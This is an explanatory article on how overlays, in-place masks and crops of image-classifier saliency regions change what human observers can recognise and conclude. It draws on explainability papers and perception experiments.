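# Overlays, masks and crops: how the display of an image explanation shapes what people conclude

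## Three ways to show a highlighted region, and what each removes

An image explanation marks the part of a picture that mattered to a computer model's output. The usual ways to display that part are to lay colour over the picture, hide everything else, or cut the part out and rescale it. Each removes different information, so people who see the same part in different displays judge it from different evidence.

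### Classifiers, saliency maps and regions

The models being explained are mostly image classifiers, programs that take in a photograph and return a label such as "lighthouse" or "sparrow". The program receives the photograph as a grid of numbers. By the standard convention, a grey pixel is one number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel is three such numbers, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write the computation as ŷ = g(f(x)). The feature extractor f turns the image x into intermediate numbers called features, and the classifier head g turns the features into the prediction ŷ. Most classifiers now in use contain millions of learned weights with no obvious individual meaning, so the label alone does not show what in the photograph produced it.

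A saliency map is a grid of numbers that estimates how much each part of a photograph mattered to the model's output. One method Birchfield describes takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The resulting maps tend to be noisy. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, uses feature maps, the coarse grids of activity in a late layer of the network. It averages the gradients of the class score with respect to each feature map into one weight per map, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative totals to zero. Software then stretches the result to the size of the photograph.

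In ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) describe in *This Looks Like That*, the last grid is only 7 × 7 for an input of 224 × 224 pixels. When a 7 × 7 grid is stretched over a photograph 1024 pixels wide, each cell covers a patch about 146 pixels across. The smooth edge of a coloured blob on such a photograph comes from interpolation and does not mark a precise boundary.

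Many displays have to mark each pixel as important or not, so they set a cutoff and highlight the region formed by the pixels above it. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video models, lists three ways to set the cutoff: keep the n most relevant parts, keep every part above a minimum relevance, or add parts in order of relevance until their total reaches a target. For example, suppose a map has four cells with the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Keeping only the most relevant cell gives a region of one cell, a minimum of 0.5 gives two cells, and a target of 90% of the total relevance gives three. A researcher can also fix the region's area. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) kept the most important 5% of every image. Fixing the area makes regions comparable in size across images, but it cuts into large objects and spills over the edges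 of small ones.

Some methods choose the region to highlight without first making a map. The method in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) covers patches of the image and highlights the patch that, when covered, gives the lowest score for the given attribute.

A concept is a visual pattern, such as black and white stripes, that a model responds to across many images. Viewers see it through example regions from those images. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) ask that each example be meaningful on its own, that the examples resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and that the pattern matter to the prediction. A selection rule determines which examples viewers see. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) proposes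 choosing images in which a unit of the network contributed most to a prediction, to complement the older practice of choosing images that activate the unit most.

A prototype is a patch of a training image that a model stores and compares with new images. ProtoPNet stores ten for each bird species. It measures the distance between each patch of a new photograph's features and each prototype, converts that distance into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and the wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing.

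### Why people judge regions

A classifier can be right for a bad reason, as Birchfield demonstrates with a small classifier for cats and automobiles. He added a white square, 5 × 5 pixels, to the top-left corner of every automobile picture in the training set but not to the cat pictures. The resulting classifier got 98.0% of test images right when the square was present and 63.0% when it was missing, while one trained on clean pictures scored 86.5% on the clean test. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the square on every marked test image, which revealed a problem that the 98.0% score alone would have hidden.

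Birchfield knew where the square was, so a program could do the counting. In ordinary use nobody knows the shortcut in advance, so somebody has to look at the highlighted corner and see that it has nothing to do with cars. Real cases are less clear-cut. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, worry about factory classifiers that reject a metal part because of its background or serial number. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for "basketball" in a widely used classifier was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. Whether that is a fault depends on what the classifier is for, which a person has to decide.

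Müller and colleagues argue that automated scores are not enough, because the usual ones measure fidelity, meaning whether the map marks the pixels that the model relied on. A map can be perfectly faithful and still mark pixels that mean nothing to the person who must act on the result. The authors are also wary of asking people for ratings, because a rating presupposes that people know what information they need. They prefer to give people a task and measure their performance. They concede that a region may make sense to people but misrepresent what the model relied on. Human judgement therefore adds to fidelity tests but cannot replace them.

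Wan and colleagues treat the presentation of an explanation separately from the method that computed it. They group heatmaps with segmentation masks, since both mark places in the image, and put prototypes and patches under "exemplars". That is a sensible way to classify methods, but heatmaps and masks can differ greatly for the observer, the person who looks at the explanation and makes the judgement. A heatmap leaves the photograph visible, while a mask may hide most of it, so it helps to define the formats by what they do to pixels.

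### The same region in three formats

Suppose a 1024 × 1024 pixel photograph shows a green bottle on a crowded kitchen table, and an explanation method that follows the edges of objects has highlighted the bottle. The bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the highlighted region, is 160 pixels wide and 328 tall, so it covers 52,480 of the image's 1,048,576 pixels, or about 5%.

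**Overlay.** An overlay lays colour, shading or outlines over the full image, which stays visible. The coloured version mixes a picture of the saliency map into the photograph:

displayed image = b × colour(S) + (1 − b) × image

Here S is the saliency map, colour(S) turns each of its numbers into a colour, and b is the opacity, between 0 and 1. Take one pixel of the bottle with the value (40, 160, 60), a clear green, and lay pure red, (255, 0, 0), over it at 50%. The red channel becomes 0.5 × 255 + 0.5 × 40 = 147.5, the green falls to 80 and the blue to 30. The result is brown. A neighbouring pixel in a highlight on the glass, (80, 200, 100), becomes (167.5, 100, 50). The two pixels used to differ by 40 in every channel and now differ by 20. In general an even tint leaves a fraction 1 − b of the contrast beneath it, so the detail fades exactly where the explanation directs the eye. (Anyone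 who tries this in code should check the channel order. Birchfield warns that the OpenCV library loads colours with blue first, and there the same three numbers for red produce a blue tint.)

The formula applies the same b everywhere, including where the saliency is zero. Zero is dark blue on jet, a common rainbow color scale, so the table around the bottle turns bluish and loses half its contrast as well. A designer can prevent this by making the overlay more transparent where the saliency is lower.

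Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, write out the formula as existing software commonly applies it. The software divides S by its largest value before applying the formula, then divides the finished picture by its largest value to fill the range of brightness. Because of the first division, a map that peaks at 0.02 and a map that peaks at 0.9 both reach full red, so the viewer learns where the support for a prediction lies but not how strong it was. When Norrenbrock and colleagues show single features of their own model, they multiply each map by the feature's activation relative to its average in images where it is active, capped at 1, so that a weak response stays pale.

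**In-place mask.** An in-place mask hides everything outside the region and leaves the region at its original position and size. It needs a mask M that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

displayed image = M × image + (1 − M) × fill

The fill is whatever replaces the hidden pixels. With a black fill, the green pixel stays at (40, 160, 60), while a table pixel of (190, 150, 110) becomes (0, 0, 0). At least 95% of the frame goes black. *REVEX* lists other fills: the mean colour of the image or of the removed part, a blurred copy, an upscaled copy, and inpainting, which generates a plausible background. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same operation to test classifiers, keeping the top-ranked pixels and blacking out or blurring the rest.

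The mask preserves the bottle's position and size within the frame but removes the glasses and plates that would have helped a viewer judge its actual size. The mask is also binary, so a pixel just above the threshold looks as important as the peak of the map, while a pixel just below it disappears.

An **isolated crop** cuts out the bounding box and resizes it to a standard size, such as the 224 × 224 input that ProtoPNet uses for birds. Resizing the bottle's 160 × 328 box to that size multiplies its width by 224/160 = 1.4 and its height by 224/328 = 0.68. The bottle then appears about twice as wide for its height as it was, and a viewer who has only the crop cannot tell that its proportions have changed.

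Resizing also recomputes the pixels. In the common bilinear method, which Birchfield describes, each new pixel is a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. The bottle's 160 columns become 224 with no added detail, and its 328 rows merge into 224. Shrinking an image by skipping rows can be worse, because fine, regular texture may then form patterns that weren't in the scene. Birchfield's example is a brick wall that breaks up into speckle.

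Padding removes the distortion. Adding 84 columns of fill on each side makes a square of 328 × 328, and shrinking that by a factor of 0.68 leaves the bottle 109 pixels wide and 224 tall, with its true proportions. The viewer still can't tell its original size, because a bottle half as large, 80 × 164 pixels in the photograph, would also come out at 109 × 224 when padded and resized to the same final square. Losing the size hardly matters for a bottle on a kitchen table, but whether a metal casting is sound may depend on the size of a hole in it, as Posada-Moreno and colleagues point out.

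In exchange, the crop magnifies the region. When the entire photograph is shrunk to 224 × 224, the bottle occupies about 35 × 72 pixels. The stretched crop gives it twenty times as many. If the label on the bottle is the important detail, the crop may be the only one of these displays in which it is legible at 224 × 224.

Crops differ in how they treat a region's outline. To show a prototype, Chen and colleagues cut out the smallest rectangle that encloses all pixels at or above the 95th percentile of an activation map, so the corners include some background. ACE, the concept method of Ghorbani and colleagues, resizes segments ignoring their proportions and fills the space between each segment's outline and its rectangle.

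The table shows what a viewer can still recover from each display. Its entries apply to a coloured overlay of moderate opacity, a plain fill and a tight rectangular crop.

| Property | Overlay | In-place mask | Crop, stretched | Crop, padded to a square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail inside the region | Weakened; colours shift | Intact | Resampled; often magnified | Resampled; often magnified |
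| Context | Kept, sometimes tinted | Lost | Lost, except in the corners of the box | Lost, except in the corners of the box |
| Position | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Size relative to the scene | Kept | Kept relative to the frame only | Lost | Lost |
| Proportions | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Outline of the region | Vague, unless a line marks it | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Graded importance | Kept, relative to the map's own peak | Lost | Lost | Lost |

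Masks and crops don't show graded importance, because a threshold reduces the map to ones and zeros before they are drawn. An overlay can be drawn without a threshold.

### Forms in between

Many of the displays in published studies fall between these definitions. The simplest is dimming, where the fill is a darkened copy of the photograph, with every value multiplied by some fraction a. At a = 0 the display is a black in-place mask, and at a = 1 it is the original photograph. At a = 0.3 the table pixel (190, 150, 110) becomes (57, 45, 33), which is dark but still recognisably part of a table. A blurred fill keeps large shapes and colours around the region but removes fine detail such as lettering.

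Lines can replace colour. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) ranks heatmaps first, contours second and binary masks last by how much of a saliency map they convey. To draw contours, the software picks a minimum saliency, spaces further levels evenly up to the maximum, and draws a curve at each, like the height lines on a map. Contours preserve some of the grading and leave the photograph's colours unchanged between the lines. A single outline at one threshold loses the grading but covers even fewer pixels. A box also covers few pixels, but its corners can include areas outside the highlighted region.

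A crop can include a margin. Extending the bottle's box by 100 pixels on every side gives a 360 × 528 crop, of which the original box makes up 28%. This restores some of the table but shrinks the bottle, which is 68 pixels wide and 139 tall once the crop is padded and resized to 224 × 224. Another option is to cut a 328 × 328 square from the photograph. This keeps the bottle's proportions without padding, and the 84 columns of pixels on each side of the box show real surroundings instead of fill.

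Interaction can restore the order of importance that a single binary mask hides. In the mock-ups of *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), which explained bird identifications, a slider made the mask grow or shrink, so a user who moved it could see which parts entered first.

Designers also put formats next to each other. Chen and colleagues show, in one row, the test bird with a box around the matching patch, the prototype as a cut-out, and the activation map laid over the bird. Participants in *SketchXplain* (2026), a study of systems that recognize emotions from faces, learned the format from a pair of pictures, with the full photograph of a happy face on the left and only its salient parts, mainly the open mouth, on the right. Showing formats together spares viewers some guesswork, but it also makes a study's results harder to interpret, because a good result cannot be credited to any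 one picture.

### Three tests of what observers conclude

Experiments on these displays mostly rely on a few tasks, and the tasks measure different things.

In a recognition test, observers say what a partly shown image depicts. The user study in *MorphoSHAP* (2026) used 150 photographs, each from a different class. Participants saw a heatmap beside the corresponding masked image and answered the question "What is this object?" The researchers controlled the size of the masked region to keep the comparison fair. A correct answer means that the visible part was enough for a person to recognize the object, but it does not show whether that part was enough for the model.

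In an intruder test, observers find the one example that does not belong to a set. Ghorbani and colleagues showed six images at a time, one of them conceptually different from the rest. The task measures whether people see the examples of a concept as belonging together, and an observer can pass it without being able to name the concept.

In a prediction test, observers use explanations to predict the model's output. Participants in *VisionLogic* (2025) first studied images with explanations and the model's predictions, and they could look back at these examples during the test. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong, so an observer who recognises every object can still do badly.

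## What people lose when context, position or proportions are missing

A recognition test scores each answer as right or wrong, but observers can go wrong in different ways. If a display shows only a piece of the shoulder of the green bottle on the kitchen table, one person may have no idea what it is, and another may be sure it is a vase. A third may correctly say "bottle" but be unable to tell whether it stood on the table or appeared on a poster behind the table. The test scores "no idea" and "vase" as equal failures, although the confident mistake is more likely to mislead someone who is checking a model. It scores "bottle" as fully correct, even though the third person can't tell where the bottle was.

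Most of the evidence on these losses comes from general vision research that used photographs, line drawings and faces. The researchers chose what to show without using saliency maps, so applying their numbers to explanation displays is extrapolation. The recognition test in *MorphoSHAP* did use an explanation display, but it put a heatmap beside the masked image, so its results cannot isolate the effect of missing context. The closest match is a set of experiments in which people labelled isolated pieces of photographs, because they in effect saw an in-place mask.

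### Whole objects with and without their surroundings

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, measured how much an object's setting affects whether people detect it in a single glance. Each of 96 students read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, which was too brief for them to look at a second spot. A dot then marked a place in the scene, and the student said whether the named object had been there. Students missed 24.9% of the objects that fitted their surroundings and 45.0% of those that broke one or more of the ordinary relations between objects and scenes.

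The table gives the results for objects that broke a single relation. d′ combines misses with false alarms, where a student reported an object that was not there. It is 0 when people cannot tell whether an object is present, and it rises as they get better at telling. The researchers adjusted the figures for the object's size on the screen, its distance from the centre and how well the surrounding lines camouflaged it.

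| Relation broken | Example | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | A hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 |
| Interposition | A building visible through the hydrant | 1.77 |
| Probability | A hydrant in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Support | A hydrant floating in the air | 1.24 |
| Position | A hydrant on top of a mailbox | 1.05 |
| Size | A hydrant larger than a building | 0.61 |

Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson later disputed whether such results show a change in what people see, as Davenport (2005) explains in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*. After a glimpse of a living room, people are more likely to say yes when asked about a sofa than after a glimpse of a street, whether or not there was a sofa. Biederman and his co-authors averaged the false alarms for likely and unlikely names together, which made people look better at detecting objects that fitted the scene than they were. When Hollingworth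 and Henderson kept the false alarms separate, the advantage disappeared. It was also absent when people chose between two names that fitted the scene equally well or equally badly.

Davenport and Mary Potter ran four experiments that avoided suggesting any object's name. They pasted a foreground object into each of 28 colour photographs of places, showed each picture for 80 milliseconds, and asked people to type what they had seen. Half the objects fitted the place, such as a sofa in a living room, and half were swapped, such as a zebra in the living room. In 168 trials with swapped objects, people typed the name of the object that fitted the place, such as "sofa" for the zebra, only once. This should have happened often if context only prompted guesses.

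| Task | Fitting pair | Unfitting pair | Shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Name the background | 70% | 54% | 68% |

People named objects better in fitting surroundings than in unfitting ones, but they did best when the object was on a plain white background. This is the most useful result in the table for someone who prepares masks and crops, because an unfitting scene gives the observer misleading evidence, while a blank fill gives no evidence. How well people name a zebra in a living room is therefore a poor guide to how well they name one on white. Davenport suggests that an isolated object benefits from a clear contour. An in-place mask that follows the object's edge provides the same benefit.

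The 91% figure deserves some caution. Each experiment had only 12 participants, and different people saw the isolated objects and the full scenes. The objects were complete, and the researchers had kept only those that eight raters named consistently after a half-second view. Biederman and colleagues also describe a conference paper by Klatsky and colleagues in which people detected uncamouflaged objects more readily in a normal scene than alone, a slightly contrary result. Together, the results suggest that hiding the context of a whole, clearly outlined object hardly impairs naming, and may help when the scene is cluttered.

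The advantage of scenes that fit an object over scenes that don't is better supported than its explanation. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) reports the same advantage in a new naming experiment. Davenport (2007) put more than one object in the foreground and found that people reported the objects more accurately when they came from the same setting, whether or not the background matched. A crop with a margin may therefore help by including one related object, even if it doesn't show enough to identify the room.

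Observers need to judge how an object relates to its scene as well as name it. In a second experiment, Biederman and colleagues told 48 people which object to look for and where it would appear, and asked whether anything was wrong with its relation to the scene. From a 150-millisecond view, people caught 88% of the violations and raised false alarms on 10.3% of the normal objects. A tight crop makes this judgement impossible. The hydrant on the mailbox and the hydrant on the pavement produce the same cut-out, so an observer will name both correctly without learning that one is in the wrong place. Similarly, a crop of the basketball jerseys that Ghorbani and colleagues found can show that the model responds to jerseys, but not whether players were wearing them.

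### Pieces of objects

Losing context does much more harm when an explanation marks only part of an object, as explanation methods often do. In *Analyzing Semantic Segmentation Using Hybrid Human-Machine CRFs*, Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues (2013) wanted to know which steps of an image-labelling program people would do better. Their software divided each photograph along visible edges into about 65 segments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the pixels of one segment, at its original position and size, in an otherwise empty rectangle that stood for the photograph. They picked a label from a list of 21, such as "cow", "road" or "water", and could pick several if unsure.

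Ten people labelled each segment, and their most popular answer was correct for 72.2% of the segments, averaged over the categories. When the software divided each photograph into about 19 larger segments, the figure rose to 84.3%. When people saw everything inside a box drawn around a whole object, they recognised 98.8%. These scores overstate how well an individual recognises images, because a vote among ten people cancels many errors and choosing from 21 labels is easier than answering an open question. The researchers also left out segments of 500 pixels or fewer.

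In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Scene Understanding*, the later, longer version of the study, Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues removed that size limit. They drew 50 segments of any size from each category and gave people progressively more information about the rest of the picture, without revealing the photograph itself. They added the names of the categories it contained, then boxes around the objects, then the objects' approximate shapes, and finally the type of scene. The table separates "things", which have a characteristic shape, like cars and cats, from "stuff", which does not, like grass and sky.

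| What people saw | All categories | Things | Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment alone | 30.7% | 21.1% | 54.7% |
| Also the names of categories present | 74.6% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Also boxes around objects | 83.6% | 96.3% | 52.0% |
| Also object shapes | 84.6% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Also the type of scene | 86.7% | 97.6% | 59.3% |

People recognised isolated segments of "stuff", such as grass, more than twice as often as segments of "things", such as cats. They correctly labelled 82% of the grass segments but none of the 50 cat segments, because grass looks like grass wherever it is cut, while a patch of cat shows only fur. In an image explanation, a texture such as stripes or foliage can therefore remain recognisable after a crop that would make part of an animal unrecognisable.

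People did not always seem to know when they had mislabelled a segment. Mottaghi and colleagues found that people tended to confuse categories that look alike, such as cats with cows and boats with aeroplanes. On a harder set of photographs with 34 categories, people labelled 50.7% of segments correctly and took boats for buildings 62% of the time, perhaps because a flat, pale piece of hull with a row of windows looks like a wall. The study did not measure confidence, but most people gave the same wrong answer for boats when they could have ticked several boxes to signal doubt, which suggests a shared misreading rather than random guessing.

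A misreading can also persist after more of the picture becomes visible. In a 1964 experiment, Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter slowly brought blurred pictures into focus. People who started from a very blurred version needed a sharper picture to recognise the object than people who started from a moderately blurred one. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (2020) attributes the delay to viewers initially grouping parts of the blurred image wrongly, which shapes what they see next. The finding is relevant to displays that start with a small region and enlarge it, such as the mask with a slider in *Interactivity x Explainability*. An observer who decides early that the fragment is a wall may take longer to see the boat than one who saw the larger region first. Bruner and Potter varied blur, not area, so this risk still needs to be tested.

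### When the surroundings supply the answer

When observers were told which categories the picture contained, their accuracy on cat segments rose from 0% to 92%, although the fur on the screen had not changed. An observer who knows that a picture contains a cat and a carpet can identify a fragment as cat because it is plainly not carpet. That is a reasonable way to identify a fragment, but it is a problem when the display is meant to show what the region itself contains, because the correct answer then comes partly from pixels that the explanation did not mark.

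Another test by Mottaghi and colleagues measured how much the surroundings contribute. They replaced the inside of each object's box with only the lines between segments. People recognised 54% of the objects when the box was shown alone and 94% when the rest of the scene was visible around it. The lines were the same in both cases, so the surroundings account for the extra 40 points. An overlay keeps those surroundings in view, so observers who call a vague patch of colour on a desk a computer mouse may have recognised the mouse, or they may know what usually lies next to a keyboard.

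Expectation also makes people report things that are not there. In the first experiment by Biederman and colleagues, students who had seen a kitchen were more likely to report an absent frying pan than an absent truck. The researchers allow that this could be sophisticated guessing. When someone reads an overlay, it hardly matters whether they perceived an object or guessed it, because they write the same answer either way.

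Context can lower accuracy as well as inflate it. In the table above, adding boxes around objects cut the score for stuff from 64.7% to 52.0%. For sky alone, the score fell from 64% with the bare segment to 44% with the boxes. Mottaghi and colleagues left the cause for future work. People may have labelled a piece of sky "aeroplane" because it was inside an aeroplane's box. If so, they could make the same mistake with any overlay whose colour falls partly on an object and partly on its background, naming the object when the model may have used the background.

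There is even evidence that people perceive objects less well when the objects fit the scene. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 participants in total. One measured how quickly people detected a change, and the other measured how accurately they discriminated objects in a task free of response bias. In both, people did worse with objects that fitted the scene. The study was based on the theory that the brain devotes less processing to what it already predicts. Davenport's participants, by contrast, named fitting objects more accurately. The different tasks may explain the conflicting results, since a fitting scene can help people name an object correctly while making them less attentive to its details. This possibility matters when observers need to notice a small defect in an object they expect to see.

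### Position and arrangement

An object's position is informative only in relation to something else. Biederman and colleagues found that a hydrant on top of a mailbox was harder to detect than one on the pavement, but a viewer has to see the mailbox to know that the hydrant is misplaced. An in-place mask keeps the hydrant's coordinates but removes the mailbox, so the viewer has only the weaker cue of position in the frame, where a region near the top is more likely to be sky than road. Bar and Ullman (1996) found in *Spatial context in recognition* that people recognised individual objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in proper rather than improper spatial relations.

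The arrangement of parts within an object also matters, and faces show this most clearly. Tanaka and Farah (1993), in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, taught 20 students the names of six computer-drawn faces. To answer "Which is Larry's nose?", the students chose between two isolated noses. To answer "Which is Larry?", they chose between two whole faces that were identical except for those same noses. In both cases, only the nose distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. Students chose correctly 62% of the time with isolated parts and 73% with whole faces. Guessing would give 50%, so seeing the whole face nearly doubled their margin over chance, from 12 points to 23.

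Psychologists call this the part–whole effect. A bigger crop does not always help, however. The students also learned six scrambled faces, with the nose below and to the left of the mouth, and did better with isolated parts of these (71%) than with the whole (64%). In a further experiment, the researchers compared faces with houses. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) report that accuracy on facial features rose from 65% alone to 77% in the face, while accuracy on parts of houses was 81% alone and 79% in the house. The benefit of seeing the whole thus depended on a familiar kind of object in its normal arrangement.

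The distances between parts matter as well as their order. Tanaka and Sengco (1997), in *Features and their configuration in face recognition*, had 24 students learn faces whose eyes were either close together or far apart. The students later recognised 65% of the features in isolation, 72% in a face with the other eye spacing and 77% in the face as they had learned it. Recognition of mouths, which the researchers never moved, rose from 70% to 74% to 81% across the same conditions. When the researchers analysed mouths and noses together, however, the drop in recognition from changing the eye spacing was only marginally significant. Recognition was lowest for isolated features in every comparison, so seeing a feature in a face with the wrong eye spacing still helped more than seeing it alone.

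Students in these experiments could all recognize a nose as a nose, but they were less able to tell whose it was, so asking them "What is this?" would not have revealed the effect. Similarly, an observer who sees only a cropped mouth in an explanation of a face classifier can name it, but may judge the person's identity or expression less well than with the whole face. The results for houses are a reason not to assume an equal loss for car doors or window frames. It is unclear how much people would lose with a classifier of bird species, since a bird's head is part of a regular arrangement, but most people don't know birds the way they know faces.

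### Size and proportions

In the experiment by Biederman and colleagues, objects of the wrong size were the hardest to detect, with a d′ of 0.61 against 1.70 for normal objects. Objects that were the wrong size, floating and in an unlikely scene all at once were easier to detect, with a d′ of 0.76. They should have been harder if each broken relation adds to the difficulty, so the figure for size probably depends partly on the particular 21 drawings it came from. Even so, objects were clearly harder to detect when they appeared to be the wrong size.

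The researchers use "familiar size" to mean an object's usual size compared with other objects, not the area it covers on the screen. In a drawn kitchen, a designer can make a chair look smaller than a cup or larger than a refrigerator by moving it nearer to or farther from the viewer while keeping its size in pixels the same. An in-place mask therefore preserves less than it seems to, because a full-size wine bottle and a miniature one close to the camera can look the same when the table is hidden.

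Missing size information seems to harm naming much less than false size information does. People still named 91% of Davenport's objects on white, which had no neighbours to show their scale. Missing size information does more harm to judgements that depend on scale, such as whether a hole in a metal casting is dangerous. Naming also depends on size when two things share a shape, such as a car and a toy car, and an observer who assumes the ordinary size will then misname the toy without any doubt.

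Changing the proportions of a picture leaves many objects recognisable. Hole, George and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of Geometric Distortions on Face-Recognition Performance*, stretched pictures of familiar faces. People recognised faces stretched to twice their normal height just as well as undistorted ones. Stretching faces sideways impaired recognition somewhat in one experiment, but not in a second that examined it more closely. Recognition also suffered when the researchers stretched only the top or bottom half of a face.

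People can therefore tolerate a stretch that affects the whole picture evenly, as resizing a crop to a square does. The bottle in the earlier example came out about twice as wide for its height as it should have been, a distortion similar in degree to that of the faces. If the same tolerance applies to objects, most people would still call it a bottle. They would be less able to say what kind, because a slender wine bottle at double width resembles a squat flask. Viewers can also compare a familiar face with their memory of it, but they have no such memory to help them correct for the stretch when a crop shows an unfamiliar machine part.

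### How much of the object has to be visible

In Mottaghi and colleagues' study, labelling scores rose as more was shown, from 72.2% for small segments to 84.3% for larger ones and 98.8% for whole objects in their boxes. The change for a single picture can be more abrupt than these averages suggest.

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, searched for the smallest fragments that people can still recognise. They made five reduced versions of a recognisable picture. They made four by cropping the picture by 20%, keeping a different corner each time, and the fifth by lowering the resolution by 20%. They asked people online to name what they saw. Each person saw only one fragment from any given picture, so that a larger view could not give away the answer to a smaller one. Whenever more than half recognised a reduced version, the researchers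 reduced it again in the same five ways.

The search stopped at what the researchers call a minimal recognisable image. More than half of people can name it, but fewer than half can name any of its five reduced versions. The share of people who recognised the object fell by roughly 70 percentage points on average between a minimal image and its reduced version, even though the two pictures often look almost the same. A viewer may need a small detail, such as the end of a contour, to make sense of the rest of the fragment.

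Explanation displays often differ by this much for arbitrary reasons. Raising a cutoff from the 95th to the 96th percentile of a saliency map removes a fifth of the region's pixels. At worst, such a change could turn a region that nearly everyone recognises into one that hardly anyone does, while the model and the saliency map stay the same. This worst case is not typical, because the researchers deliberately reduced each fragment until recognition was about to fail. A region that shows most of a bottle can lose a fifth of its area and still look like a bottle, and a region of featureless glass was already unrecognisable before the cut.

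## Showing the region as a coloured overlay

An overlay keeps the whole photograph visible however small the highlighted region is, which avoids the problem of unrecognisable fragments. However, its colours depend on display settings unrelated to the model, and observers can answer many questions from the photograph alone.

### From saliency values to colours

A designer must first choose a colour scale, which assigns a colour to each saliency value. Jet, the rainbow scale, runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red, so its brightness rises and then falls. In a black-and-white print, the most and least important areas can look equally dark. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses cividis instead. On this scale, equal steps in value look about equally large, and people with colour-vision deficiencies can read it.

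Some designers give the colours a meaning of their own, which does not always help. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, describes an experiment with radiologists who looked for bone fractures. The less experienced radiologists were more accurate with an ordinary heatmap than with a map that used red and blue to signal whether a fracture was present. For the more experienced ones, the colours made no difference, but a finely detailed map worked better than a coarse one. (Romy Müller also led the 2023 study that kept the most important 5% of every image.)

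Raising the opacity makes the colours easier to read but hides more of the photograph. The photograph also alters the colours. Pure red at 50% opacity over a white plate, (255, 255, 255), gives (255, 128, 128), a pale pink, while the same red over a black pan, (0, 0, 0), gives (128, 0, 0), a dark maroon. The plate and the pan have the same saliency, but a viewer who takes brighter to mean more important will rank the plate higher. Putting the coloured map next to the photograph avoids this, but viewers must then match positions across two pictures. Interactive displays, the subject of *Interactivity x Explainability*, can let viewers switch the colour on and off.

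Cut-offs decide which saliency values get different colours. Yayan Zhao, Mingwei Li and Matthew Berger define them in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* for a map whose values t run from 0 to 1. Every value up to a lower cut-off p₀ gets the colour at the bottom of the scale, and every value above an upper cut-off p₁ gets the colour at the top. A value in between lands at this point on the scale:

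(t − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

With cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.8, a value of 0.4 is rescaled to 0.2 and a value of 0.6 stays at 0.6, so the gap between them doubles. A value of 0.2 looks the same as 0, and 0.85 looks the same as 1. If the two cut-offs are equal, the heatmap has only two colours and becomes a binary mask.

An upper cut-off on the colour scale stops a few extreme values from taking up most of the range. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023), which draws heatmaps of unusual areas in images, sets the top of the scale at the 99th percentile of all values in the set of images. If one pixel reached 50 while all the others stayed below 5, a scale that ended at 50 would squeeze the others into its bottom tenth. A cut-off at 5 gives them the full range of colours, but the viewer can no longer tell 5 from 50.

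*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the results of two ways to enlarge a coarse Grad-CAM map. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each cell's value to every pixel it covers, which produces visible blocks. Bilinear enlargement blends neighbouring cells into a smooth blob.

When a 7 × 7 map is stretched over the 1024-pixel photograph of the kitchen table, the centres of neighbouring cells are about 146 pixels apart. If two neighbouring cells have values of 0.2 and 0.8, blending makes the value climb steadily from one centre to the other. A cut-off of 0.35 then puts the edge of the colour 37 pixels from the weaker centre, while a cut-off of 0.65 puts it 110 pixels away. The edge moves by 73 pixels, almost half the width of the bottle, across a stretch where the original map has no values. In the blocky version, both cut-offs put the edge on the border between the cells. Wall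 and colleagues offer a different remedy: combining maps from all of a network's convolutional layers, since the earlier layers usually have finer grids.

### Why a weak response can look strong

Scaling is the setting most likely to mislead, because software commonly divides each map by its own peak. Suppose that the maps for two photographs of bottles peak at 0.2 and 0.9, and have these values in three places:

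| Place | Weak map | Strong map | Either map, divided by its own peak | Weak map, divided by 0.9 | Strong map, divided by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Neck of the bottle | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Label | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |

Dividing each label's response by its own peak makes both labels appear in the same full red, although one response is four and a half times as strong as the other.

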